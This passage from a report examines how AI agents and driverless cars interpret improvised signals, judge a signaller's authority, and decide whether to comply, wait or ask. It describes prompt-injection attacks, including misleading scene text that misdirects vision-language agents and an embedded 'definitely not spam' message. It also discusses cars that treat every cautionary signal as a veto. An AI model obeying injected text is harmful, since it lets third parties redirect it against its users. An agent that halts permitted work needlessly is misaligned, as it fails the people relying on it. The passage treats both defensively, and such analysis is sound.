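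*L*₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × Σ *P*(ℒ) × *S*₁(*u* | *w*, ℒ)

where the sum covers all the lexicons she considers possible. They developed this to explain why "John has the ability to finish the homework" hints that he won't, while "John can finish the homework" doesn't. The two sentences have the same literal meaning, but one takes more effort to say. If the longer one might have a specialised meaning, it is most worth the effort when the speaker wants to convey something that the listener wouldn't otherwise expect. Bergen and colleagues report that people behave like this even with signals that have no prior meaning, using costly ones for unlikely messages. By the same logic, a flagger who replaces his usual flick of the hand with a large two-armed wave probably means something unusual.

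But uncertainty about meanings is not enough by itself. In the box game, the token can go on any of three boxes and the scorpion can be in any of the three, so there are six ways to match token positions to scorpion positions one to one. If all six are equally likely, averaging over them leaves the scorpion equally likely to be in any box. Something has to favour one mapping over the others. In the homework example, the difference in effort did this, but putting the token on one box takes no more effort than putting it on another.

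If the listener considers only the two natural conventions, with the earlier priors of 0.2 and 0.8, the formula gives a 20% chance that the scorpion is under the token on inversion trials, which is the same as the prior. The equations also leave out the axes, even though taking away one axe was enough to change what most senders did. They model a speaker who wants the listener to believe the right thing, but they don't account for what the listener can do with that belief.

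### Taking actions into account

Several researchers have tried to connect what a signal means with what it would be useful for the other person to do. They usually start by assuming that partners divide up the work sensibly. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which an adult asks a toddler for an object. Two identical objects are equally far from the child, but only one is within the adult's reach. Toddlers fetch the object outside the adult's reach more often when the adult's hands are free than when they are full, presumably because an adult with free hands wouldn't need help getting the closer one.

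In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025) tested this kind of reasoning in adults. Participants saw a target item on a grid and could either walk to it or send a partner a single word for a colour or shape. Every step cost money, but words were free. In one example, the target was a circle near the partner, and a purple circle lay between the two players. When a barrier made the purple circle awkward for the partner to reach, fetching it if anyone needed it became the participant's job, so the word "circle" could mean only the target.

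Participants chose the best word on 91.4% of trials when the barrier was near the partner and 77.1% when it was near the participant. An RSA model showed the opposite pattern, choosing that word on 0% and 17.5% of trials respectively. It treated both circles as equally likely interpretations, so it avoided the word because the partner might walk all the way round to the wrong one. Yun and colleagues had added the effort of walking to RSA themselves, so another version might do better. The study was small, with 21 students in the analysis and a program playing the partner. In a harder set of trials, the barrier's position made no significant difference to which word people chose, although they responded faster when it was near the partner.

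Stacy and colleagues built a model called the Imagined We, in which each partner pictures how a single planner would direct them both. The value of a signal depends on the actions it is likely to lead to:

value(signal, goal) = Σ *P*(action | signal) × *U*(action, goal)

where *U* is the reward for reaching the goal minus the cost of getting there. In simulations with nine items on the grid, pairs of these agents earned 71.5% of the best possible score. Agents using RSA with action costs earned 3.7%, and agents that divided up the work but did no pragmatic reasoning earned 19.4%. This suggests that the two kinds of reasoning are much more useful together than apart, at least when both partners run the same program.

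This approach would explain why the number of axes matters. It also fits the removal crew example, since what the tape means depends on which job the crew has come to do. However, the agents start with shared literal meanings for words such as "red" and "circle", so the approach doesn't explain how people interpret a bare token.

### Virtual bargaining

Chater offers a rival account, virtual bargaining, that doesn't need literal meanings. Each player asks which convention the two of them would agree on if they could discuss it beforehand. If the answer is obvious to both, they can act as if they had already agreed.

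To do this, a player first sets aside anything that only she knows. From what remains, she works out which signals are available, what they might have to convey and what the two players are trying to achieve. Then she looks for a convention that both would accept and follows it. With two bananas and two axes, the players would surely agree to mark the scorpion, because that would earn them more. With one banana, all six one-to-one mappings would work equally well in principle, but "put the token on the banana" is easy to state, hard to confuse and works for any number of boxes.

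Chater argues that people can avoid circular reasoning by asking what they should do together, which gives them the same starting point. Otherwise, if my best action depends on what you will do, and yours depends on what I will do, neither of us has anywhere to start.

He also concedes that the account leaves engineers with serious problems. An engineer building an agent that simulates a negotiation needs a theory of how negotiations end, which a psychologist can leave to someone else. Game theory helps only up to a point, since even agreeing on a price for a single item can be very difficult when neither side knows what it is worth to the other. Interpreting a signal should be easier than haggling, because both people usually gain from settling on the same meaning.

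The number of possible conventions is also a problem. Ten signals can be paired one to one with ten messages in more than 3.6 million ways. Chater suggests that this may matter less than it seems, because two people can arrive at the same convention without searching through all of them, as long as they share biases about where to look first.

Improvised signals are harder for an AI system to interpret than for a person. People can assume that other people know and reason much as they do, whereas an AI system has to learn how people think or have that knowledge built in. Chater points out that reasoning only one partner is likely to think of can cause as much trouble as a fact only one of them knows. An agent might find a convention that would earn the pair more than any a person would think of, and then misread every signal because the person is using the obvious one. So greater intelligence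 doesn't necessarily make an agent better at reading improvised signals.

For these reasons, he concludes that building a truly social robot may require modelling all of human knowledge and thought. This seems too pessimistic for most practical purposes. A delivery robot only needs to share people's sense of what is obvious in the situations it meets, and it can ask when it is unsure.

Bergen and colleagues also object to a similar idea, that people choose whichever convention is most salient, because it doesn't independently explain what makes a convention salient. The same objection can be made to virtual bargaining when it relies on what two people would "obviously" agree on. In practice, it depends on a human sense of which conventions are simple and natural. The assumed priors supplied that information in the calculation, and a lexicon prior would have to supply it in RSA. An agent built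 on any of these approaches would have to get it from people.

Virtual bargaining has been tested directly as a fitted model once, though in a game without signals. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in dynamic interactions by converging on tacitly agreed joint plans*, had pairs play 30 rounds in which each player could press a button to take points from the other. If exactly one player pressed, both also received a large bonus. Each player was assigned red or blue, and before each round the pair saw the roll of a die with red, blue and yellow faces. They could tacitly agree that each would press when their own colour came up, but they could equally well press on each other's colour, or ignore the die and take turns.

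In the virtual bargaining model, a player keeps a running count of when the partner presses and becomes less likely to press on the same kind of round. The model reproduced 67.0% of choices in the first experiment, modestly more than the 61.5% reproduced by the next best model, in which players repeat actions that were rewarded. The result for individual players is less clear. On a measure that penalises extra parameters more heavily, the simpler model was the best fit for 30 of the 118 players and virtual bargaining for 24.

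Le Pargneux and colleagues use the example of two drivers who face each other and both want to turn right. "I go, you stop" and "you go, I stop" are equally good agreements, so the drivers can't choose between them by reasoning alone. But if one car slows down, both drivers have a reason to choose the same agreement.

### Building on earlier exchanges

When partners communicate repeatedly, a chance success can break the tie in the same way. In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) simulated two agents that had to refer to a circle and a square using two initially meaningless words. On the first trial, the speaker picks a word at random and the listener guesses which object it means. If the guess is right, both agents take it as evidence that the word means that object and that the other word probably doesn't. They then tend to keep using that code, although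 the opposite code would have worked just as well. If the guess is wrong, the agents draw conflicting conclusions and have to resolve them over later trials.

People do something similar when they describe unfamiliar shapes. A speaker may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, say only "martini". Hawkins and colleagues explain this as uncertainty gradually decreasing. At first the speaker combines several descriptions in case one of them fails. As the listener keeps choosing correctly, the speaker can drop the parts she no longer needs.

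These conventions belong mainly to the partners who made them. When researchers replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds, speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again. But people do gradually extend conventions to new partners. In one experiment, groups of eight played a drawing game in changing pairs. Players started afresh with their first few partners, but with later partners they began with drawings closer to those they had already settled on. There were only four such groups, so Hawkins and colleagues ran a larger experiment of their own.

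Their model represents this with two levels of belief:

*P*(*φ*ₖ, *Θ* | *D*ₖ) ∝ *P*(*D*ₖ | *φ*ₖ) × *P*(*φ*ₖ | *Θ*) × *P*(*Θ*)

Here *φ*ₖ is what signals mean to a particular partner *k*, *Θ* is what they tend to mean across the community, and *D*ₖ is the record of exchanges with that partner. With a stranger, the agent relies on *Θ*. As exchanges accumulate, *φ*ₖ can move away from *Θ*, and if many partners use a signal in the same way, *Θ* changes too. The model gives recent exchanges more weight, so an early misunderstanding doesn't interfere forever.

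A household robot could use the same structure. If one resident leaves a mug upside down to show that it is clean, the robot should learn this about her fairly quickly, but it shouldn't yet assume that her flatmate means the same. If several people in the building do this, the robot can reasonably start with the guess that the next person does too.

None of this works without feedback. Hawkins and colleagues note that if a speaker can't find out how the listener understood her, or the listener can't compare his interpretation with what she intended, they have no basis for forming a convention. The robot in the kitchen therefore needs to show how it has interpreted the mug, for example by putting it back in the cupboard while the resident is there to object.

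In *The spontaneous creation of systems of conventions*, Misyak and Chater had groups play a game similar to the one with the boxes, and varied which signals were possible and what players had to convey. The groups spontaneously developed systems of conventions that suited the full range of cases. An agent that joins such a group late should try to learn how the group's signals contrast, since one token may mean what it does only because two tokens would mean something else.

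Partners can also extend a convention to things they have never discussed. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, asked 151 pairs to describe 20 abstract shapes, first separately and then again after the partners had played a game together with ten other shapes, each resembling two of the original 20. After the game, partners' descriptions of the original shapes became more alike, even though they had not discussed those shapes. This suggests that a convention is more than a name for one object.

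The change was small, about 0.03 on a similarity measure where identical descriptions score 1, and it's unclear how much came from conventions the pairs had practised repeatedly. The rise appeared larger for shapes that resembled a frequently discussed one. One statistical test strongly supported this, but the estimate was also consistent with no difference. The effect of visual similarity was clearer. The more a new shape resembled one from the game, the closer a player's description of it was to the one they had used there, and the similarity between descriptions dropped quickly as the shapes became less alike.

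An agent can extend conventions in the same cautious way. If a user has made it clear that orange tape on the router means "don't unplug this", the same tape on the modem next to it very likely means the same thing, but orange tape on a parcel in the hall is probably just holding it shut.

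## Deciding whether the signaller has authority

An agent that understands that orange tape on a router means "don't unplug this" still has to decide whether to obey it. That depends partly on who put the tape there, which could be the router's owner or a guest who wants to finish a film. Authority also depends on what is being decided. A passenger can choose a robotaxi's destination and a police officer can direct it through a red light, but neither has the authority to do the other.

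### One wave at a red light

Suppose a driverless car is waiting at a red light when somebody in the junction looks at it and beckons it forward. The wave means "come through now" whoever makes it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, an article about a November 2026 recall over junctions where people direct traffic by hand, Mack Hogan asks what happens if the person waving isn't a police officer.

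If the signaller is an officer, the car should normally go. The California Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey a traffic signal unless a police or traffic officer directs them otherwise, and it makes it an offence to wilfully refuse an officer's lawful direction. The car still has to check for cross traffic itself.

The Code also lets road authorities and their contractors station someone to direct traffic around their work, and drivers must obey that person too. This power covers only the area that the work affects, so a worker who has left that area doesn't have it, even in an orange vest. The exception for red lights names only police and traffic officers, so a car has less legal protection if it passes a red light on a road worker's signal than on an officer's. If the lights are still changing, the car can usually satisfy both rules by waiting for green and then following the worker's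 directions.

When a lorry breaks down across two lanes, a bystander might start directing cars. She has no power to override a red light, however sensible her directions are. The Code does excuse a driver who passes a red light to avoid a collision or in another emergency, and her wave may be evidence of one, though the car does not have to obey it. If she is waving the car away from a burning lorry, the fire justifies moving.

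A prankster makes the same wave to see whether the car will run the light. He still means "come through" in Grice's sense, so a car that reads the wave that way is correct. The car may be unable to tell the prankster from the bystander, but it seldom needs to, because neither can authorise it to go.

Even an officer's authority has limits. Hogan also wonders what a robotaxi should do if the police send it along a diversion that leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The officer can close the road but probably can't lift a regulator's ban by waving the car on. The car may have to pull over along the diversion and contact its operator.

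### Where authority comes from

The law is only one source of authority. A school caretaker can tell a cleaning robot to skip a classroom because of his role, and a householder can keep a delivery robot off her lawn because she owns it. Someone who has just dropped a jar of acid in a shop can warn people away from the spill because he knows what it is and is dealing with it, even though the floor isn't his.

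| Source of authority | Who might have it | Evidence an agent could use | How easily someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Police officer, flagger | Uniform, patrol car with its lights on, official closure notice | Anyone can buy a vest, but a patrol car or a notice from the city's own system is much harder to fake |
| Role | Caretaker, car park attendant, site manager | Badge, equipment, staff list | A badge is easy to copy, but a staff list that the agent can check itself is not |
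| Ownership of the thing marked | Householder, author of a file | Account details, property records, the file's history | Anyone can stick a note on someone else's property, but changing the records takes access |
| Visible responsibility for a hazard | Person guarding a spill or a hole | The hazard, and what the person is doing about it | Claiming that there is a hole is easy, but digging one is not |

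Signallers choose their own clothes and badges, so an agent should also look for evidence outside their control. Other drivers' compliance is some evidence of authority, because a prankster may fool one car but would struggle to get six human drivers in a row to cross on red. It isn't proof either, since drivers often copy the car in front. A note's location can also help. For example, only someone with a key could have taped a note inside a locked cupboard.

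Some made-up figures illustrate how much such evidence might raise the probability of authority. Suppose that 70% of the people who wave cars through red lights have the authority to do it, and that 95% of them wear a high-visibility vest, compared with 30% of the others. Seeing a vest then raises the probability of authority from 70% to 88%. Suppose also that 60% of the authorised people in vests have a patrol car beside them with its lights on, compared with 0.5% of the unauthorised people in vests. Seeing the patrol car as well raises the probability to 99.9%.

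If pranksters discover that driverless cars obey people in vests, they will start wearing vests. Once 90% of unauthorised signallers wear one, a vest raises the probability that a signaller has authority only from 70% to 71%. Evidence that is easy to fake therefore loses its value once people know that agents rely on it, and a measurement of how reliable vests are, made before the cars go into service, could soon be out of date.

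A signaller's authority can also end while the signal is still in place. The man guarding the spill no longer has a say over that part of the floor once it is clean, even if his chair is still there.

### How AI companies rank sources of instruction

Software agents face the same problem with text. An agent may get instructions from the company that trained it, the business that deployed it and the person using it, but also from any web page or file it opens. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published a document that covers whose instructions their models should follow.

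The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks sources of instruction in a "chain of command". OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by rules that it can vary between products, instructions from developers who build on its models, instructions from users, and finally default guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs, file attachments, quoted text and images have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. In one example, a developer has a model check blog comments for spam, and a cryptocurrency advertisement includes a message to language models that it is "definitely not spam". The model should still mark it as spam.

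OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision kept the basic ranking, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", although OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk.

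The revised Model Spec also has a new section on context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same level or above. So if an agent has inferred from old sticky notes that its user likes to keep drafts, it should still delete one when she asks.

People can delegate authority to a text that has none by default. In the 2025 version, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature. She implicitly wants it to follow the project's README file and any relevant comments in the code. The assistant should follow low-risk instructions that she clearly intends and ignore those unrelated to the task. If she might intend an instruction but it could have serious side effects, the assistant should ask her. Otherwise it should make its best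 guess and tell her prominently what it assumed.

How far an agent should trust a file depends partly on how much the user knows about it and controls it. An AGENTS.md file (which holds instructions for coding agents) in the current project folder probably deserves more trust than stuff.txt in a downloads folder. OpenAI tells its models not to trust a random web page at all.

Even explicit delegation has limits. In another of the 2025 examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on her company's wiki, but an attacker has edited the page to include an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should check with her before turning it off. KIberblick reports a similar example from the 2026 version, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

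Anthropic calls those whose instructions Claude is meant to act on "principals". They are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than the Model Spec does. The company hopes Claude will usually understand its situation well enough to work out any rules Anthropic might have written.

The two companies largely agree, though, about instructions found in documents. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Anthropic wants Claude to take into account that the email contains them, but not to follow them directly. Claude should also trust a channel of information only as far as its security justifies. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved. Similarly, an agent should treat a note reading "Dave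 says these can go" as a report of what Dave said, and it can ask him.

A makeshift note therefore starts with no authority under either document. It can gain some if a principal has told the agent to follow such notes, or obviously would want it to. A note with no authority can still be important information. If a user asks a robot to move a sofa down a hallway where a sheet of paper reads "wet paint", the robot should keep the sofa away from the wall. It doesn't need to know who wrote the note, because its user wouldn't want paint on the sofa.

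The police officer at the red light fits these rankings less well. She is neither a developer nor a user, and her wave reaches the car as an image, which has no authority by default in OpenAI's scheme. But the 2025 Model Spec also requires models to operate within applicable law, and neither developers nor users can override that requirement. Her wave would get its authority from that requirement. Anyone who builds a car on such a model should write the duty to obey officers into its instructions, since the model might not connect her wave to the law in time.

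OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for explicit policies. A model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and it rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. Similarly, an agent looking at a note on a door can't observe most of the facts that would settle whether the writer had authority.

### Why permission needs more authority than caution

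A driverless car should usually take a stranger's shout of "stop!" much more seriously than a shout of "go!", even though the stranger has no more authority in one case than in the other. This is because a needless stop does little harm, while a wrong decision to go could kill someone.

The threshold for treating something as a signal, from earlier in the report, can be adapted to show how large the difference is. Let *H* be the harm from going when the car should have stayed put, and *D* the cost of waiting for nothing. If *q* is the probability that a warning is sound, the car should stop when

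*q* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If *r* is the probability that a permission is sound, the car should go when

*r* > *H* / (*H* + *D*)

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as waiting, the car should act on a warning that has at least a 1% chance of being sound, but on a permission only if it is at least 99% sure the permission is sound. Assuming for simplicity that a permission is sound whenever the signaller has authority, the 88% probability from the vest alone in the earlier example is too low, but the 99.9% from the vest and the patrol car together is enough.

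Authority matters so much for permission partly because it is evidence of safety. An officer who waves one line of cars through has usually stopped the others first, but a bystander may not have. A warning can be useful even from someone with no authority, such as a child who has seen a hole in the road that the car hasn't detected.

Anthropic's constitution includes a version of this asymmetry, under which Claude should scrutinise requests to unlock behaviours more closely than requests to be more careful. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has no equally general rule, but several of its provisions also favour caution. For example, the model should default to inaction when two of its most fundamental principles conflict.

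The asymmetry no longer holds if an agent equates caution with standing still. A car that stops on a railway crossing because a stranger with no authority held up a hand has taken a serious risk. A car that refuses to leave a fire station's driveway may delay a fire engine. In both cases *D* is no longer small, and the cautious choice is to move.

Wording can mislead an agent in the same way. "Don't install this update" and "Delete this file, it's infected" both sound cautious, but obeying the first might leave a known security hole open, and obeying the second may destroy the only copy of the file. An agent should therefore consider what would happen if it complied, and require the signaller to have more authority as the possible harm increases.

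Removing a warning also counts as permission. If a man drags a barrier aside and beckons, the car needs some reason to think he has the authority to reopen the road, even though anyone could have put the barrier there. Software agents have made a related mistake by treating routine instructions as permission for things nobody meant to allow.

### The objection that anyone could stop an agent

Almost anyone can stop an agent that gives weight to every request for caution, or nearly every one. In July 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis, which then stayed still until somebody removed the cones. The protesters wanted to draw attention to the cars' effects on the city before state regulators voted on whether both companies could expand their paid services. Waymo called the protests vandalism,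 and the regulators approved the expansion that August.

The protests show that giving way isn't always harmless. A stopped robotaxi can block a bus or an ambulance, whereas a human driver would have got out and removed the cone. Someone could stop software agents on a larger scale by pasting the same "do not proceed" message into thousands of files.

But the objection is strongest against an agent that treats every request for caution as a veto. A cone on the bonnet shows only that somebody wanted to put it there, unlike a cone on the road, which is evidence of a hazard ahead. The car should still check that nobody is close enough to get hurt. After that, the cone gives it no further reason to think the street is unsafe, although the company may want a person to confirm that the sensors are clear before the car drives off.

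The threshold can also account for abuse. If a stopped car would block a bus lane, *D* might rise from a hundredth of *H* to a quarter of it, and the car would then stop only if the warning had at least a 20% chance of being sound, up from 1%. Repeated false alarms from the same source should also lower the agent's estimate of *q* for that source's next warning. A stranger can then get an agent to pause and look, but the agent stays stopped only if it can confirm a hazard or someone with authority tells it to.

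Pedestrians can already stop human drivers by stepping into the road. We use obstruction laws against the few who abuse this, rather than telling drivers not to brake for people. Driverless cars could reasonably work the same way, provided their operators can quickly send someone to clear a cone.

### Misleading signs as an attack

Stopping an agent is a nuisance, but sending it somewhere is potentially much worse. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues showed that misleading text placed in a scene can misdirect agents that run on vision-language models, which take in both images and text. The attack worked in simulated driving and drone tasks and on a small real vehicle. An attacker can do this without access to the agent's software, by placing text where its camera can see it.

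The result is a physical form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system was only supposed to read. On a computer, developers can reduce the risk by marking untrusted text, such as by putting it in specially labelled blocks, as OpenAI advises. Writing on a street has no such labels, and a city's road sign, an advertisement and an attacker's placard can all appear in the same camera frame.

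A car could defeat the attack by ignoring all writing that isn't on an official sign, but it would then also drive past a piece of cardboard reading "bridge out". An agent that reads improvised signs has to use them as information without treating them as instructions. The car can record that a sign says the bridge is out, slow down and look for the bridge. It shouldn't add a left turn to its route just because a sign says "turn left here".

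A car that acts more readily on warnings than on permissions has some protection against fake signs. A fake "safe to proceed" sign shouldn't lead it to do anything it would otherwise consider too risky, and a fake "stop" sign should delay it only briefly. A fake diversion is harder to deal with because it combines a warning with a direction. If a handwritten sign reads "road flooded, use the track", the car can treat the road as flooded without using the track. It can turn round and choose another route from its own map, or ask its operator whether the diversion is real.

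## Choosing to comply, wait or ask

Agents are rarely certain what a signal means, so they have to choose between complying, waiting and asking by comparing the likely downsides of each. A driverless car that doubts a handwritten diversion sign, for example, can ask its operator, but the traffic behind it has to wait for the reply.

### The cost of misreading a wave

Suppose a police officer waves at a car stopped at a junction, and *p* is the probability that the wave means "go". If the car goes when the officer meant it to stay, it may hit somebody, so that mistake costs 100. Waiting when the officer meant "go" costs 1. Asking the operator's staff costs 0.3, because the question delays the car about a third as long as a needless wait would. These figures are made up, and the example assumes that staff always answer correctly. The average costs are:

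- going: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- waiting: 1 × *p*
- asking: 0.3

Waiting is best when *p* is below 0.3, and going is best when *p* is above 0.997. In between, the car should ask. This range is wide because the car needs much stronger evidence to go than to wait, and asking is an easy way to get that evidence.

Now suppose a fire engine with its siren on is stuck behind the car. The penalty for a needless wait rises fifty-fold, to 50. Asking takes as long as before, so its penalty also rises fifty-fold, to 15. The car should still wait when *p* is below 0.3, because both penalties have risen by the same factor, but it should now go when *p* is above 0.85.

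| | Ordinary traffic | Fire engine behind |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of going when *p* is 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost of waiting when *p* is 0.9 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Cost of asking | 0.3 | 15 |
| Best choice when *p* is 0.9 | Ask | Go |
| Range of *p* in which the car should ask | 0.3 to 0.997 | 0.3 to 0.85 |

With the fire engine behind it and *p* at 0.9, staying put is the worst of the three choices. If staff took twice as long to answer, the penalty for asking would be 30, and the car should ask only when *p* is between 0.6 and 0.7. If the penalty were more than about 33, the car should never ask.

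The result depends heavily on the penalty assigned to going when the car shouldn't. If that penalty were 1,000, the car with the fire engine behind it should go only if *p* is above 0.985. A real car also has other options, and pulling over to let the fire engine past may be better than all three in the example.

Many driverless cars follow a simpler rule and stop when the software can't handle a situation. The car enters what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by slowing down, pulling over, stopping and turning on its hazard lights. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance until first responders steered the car out of the way. During severe weather in the same city in 2024, several cars pulled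 over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

The rule relies on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary car. They often can, and a list of failures can't show how many crashes stopping has prevented. But an agent should treat stopping as an action with its own risks, and consider both whether and where to stop.

### KnowNo and its successors

The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of *p*, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) addressed this with conformal prediction, which returns a set of options with a guaranteed error rate. KnowNo, their system, was an early one to use such a guarantee to decide when a robot should ask.

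Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model suggests four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. KnowNo doesn't take these scores at face value. The researchers first collect about 400 example situations, label the right answer in each, and record how confident the model was in it. From these they calculate a cut-off *c* such that the right answer will score at least *c* in, say, 85% of new situations. The robot then keeps every option that reaches the cut-off:

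*C* = {options *y* : confidence(*y*) ≥ *c*}

If *C* contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person. For example, if the cut-off is 0.3 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot asks which one to use. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, it heats the plastic bowl.

Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. With a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it couldn't ask for help. However, it asked at 58% of steps. A simpler method that added up the model's raw confidence scores needed help at 72% of steps to plan equally well. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the robot asks more often. In a kitchen task, replacing the language model with GPT-3.5 raised the rate of asking from 67% to 86%, and the plans still met the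 target.

The guarantee holds only if people answer faithfully and new situations come from the same mix as the examples. Both conditions are hard to meet with improvised signals. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the second is less plausible when an agent takes a series of steps. KnowNo partly deals with this by scoring each example sequence on its least confident correct step. But people keep inventing signals, and examples collected before protesters began putting cones on robotaxis would not have included any such case.

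High accuracy targets are also a problem. The car in ordinary traffic should go only if it would be right 99.7% of the time. For that target, KnowNo's basic formula would set the cut-off from just one of the 400 examples, the worst one.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model with a penalty for keeping wrong options in the set alongside the right one. With a 95% target in a simulated grid world, the model asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. In unfamiliar scenes with traffic cones, hydrants and cars, it asked at 6% of steps, compared with 11.7% after ordinary training, and still got 98.1% of its plans right with help.

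KnowNo also assumes that a robot can carry out any action it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) removes that assumption. Its robot predicts the results of ten possible movements, describes them in words and has a vision-language model judge which results fit the instruction. The robot asks a question if several different results fit, and asks a person to guide its arm if none do. For example, it might ask a question if someone tells it to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", because it doesn't know whether they are left-handed.

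The target was again 85%. Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version that relied on the model's own confidence. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to help for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in when they chose. The researchers ran only 20 trials with each type of instruction, so these differences are rough estimates.

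Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold for asking according to whether the robot completes the whole task. They try many thresholds on practice tasks, keep those that lead to few enough failures for them to be confident of meeting the target, and choose the one that needs the least help. Average success was 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher than with a similar system that never asks, and the robots met the target in most settings. Some of the gain must come directly from the expert, who supplies the right action whenever a robot asks.

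### Whether an answer would be worth having

A target success rate counts all failures equally, although driving into a pedestrian is much worse than putting a cup in the wrong bin. An agent can account for this difference by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do once it has the answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

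In the example of the wave, suppose *p* is 0.9. In ordinary traffic, the car's best choice without asking is to wait, with an average loss of 0.9. A correct answer would remove that loss, which is three times the loss from asking, so the car should ask. With the fire engine behind, the best choice without asking is to go, with an average loss of 10. A correct answer would remove that loss, but asking would add a loss of 15, so the car should go without asking.

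*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this rule to language-model agents, weighing the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. In tasks such as medical diagnosis and flight booking, this version matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REVOIR. It lists several things the user might want, predicts how the user would answer a question in each case, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

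Researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked only about a fifth as many questions as that model. A language model played the user, and real people may be less consistent or less patient.

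Having a model think for longer doesn't reliably solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort on composing a better answer. Yuan and colleagues found instead that step-by-step reasoning often led their model to treat nearly everything as ambiguous. Besides time to think, an agent needs a way to judge whether a question is worth asking.

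### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

Driverless cars usually ask questions through remote assistance. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the standard definition, in which a remote person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation it can't manage. The car's software still drives.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

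According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car would occasionally ask remote staff to confirm its choice, a precaution Waymo had introduced early in its deployment. With so many lights out at once, these requests surged and formed a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

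City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during the disruption (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said the surge in requests had also delayed hotline answers, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

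Such a backlog can grow quickly. In a hypothetical example, 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, cars hardly wait at all. At 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute, so after ten minutes a new request has 600 ahead of it and will wait 15 minutes. A car with no information about the queue will keep sending requests.

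Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as it began. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because they may need to move certain cars first.

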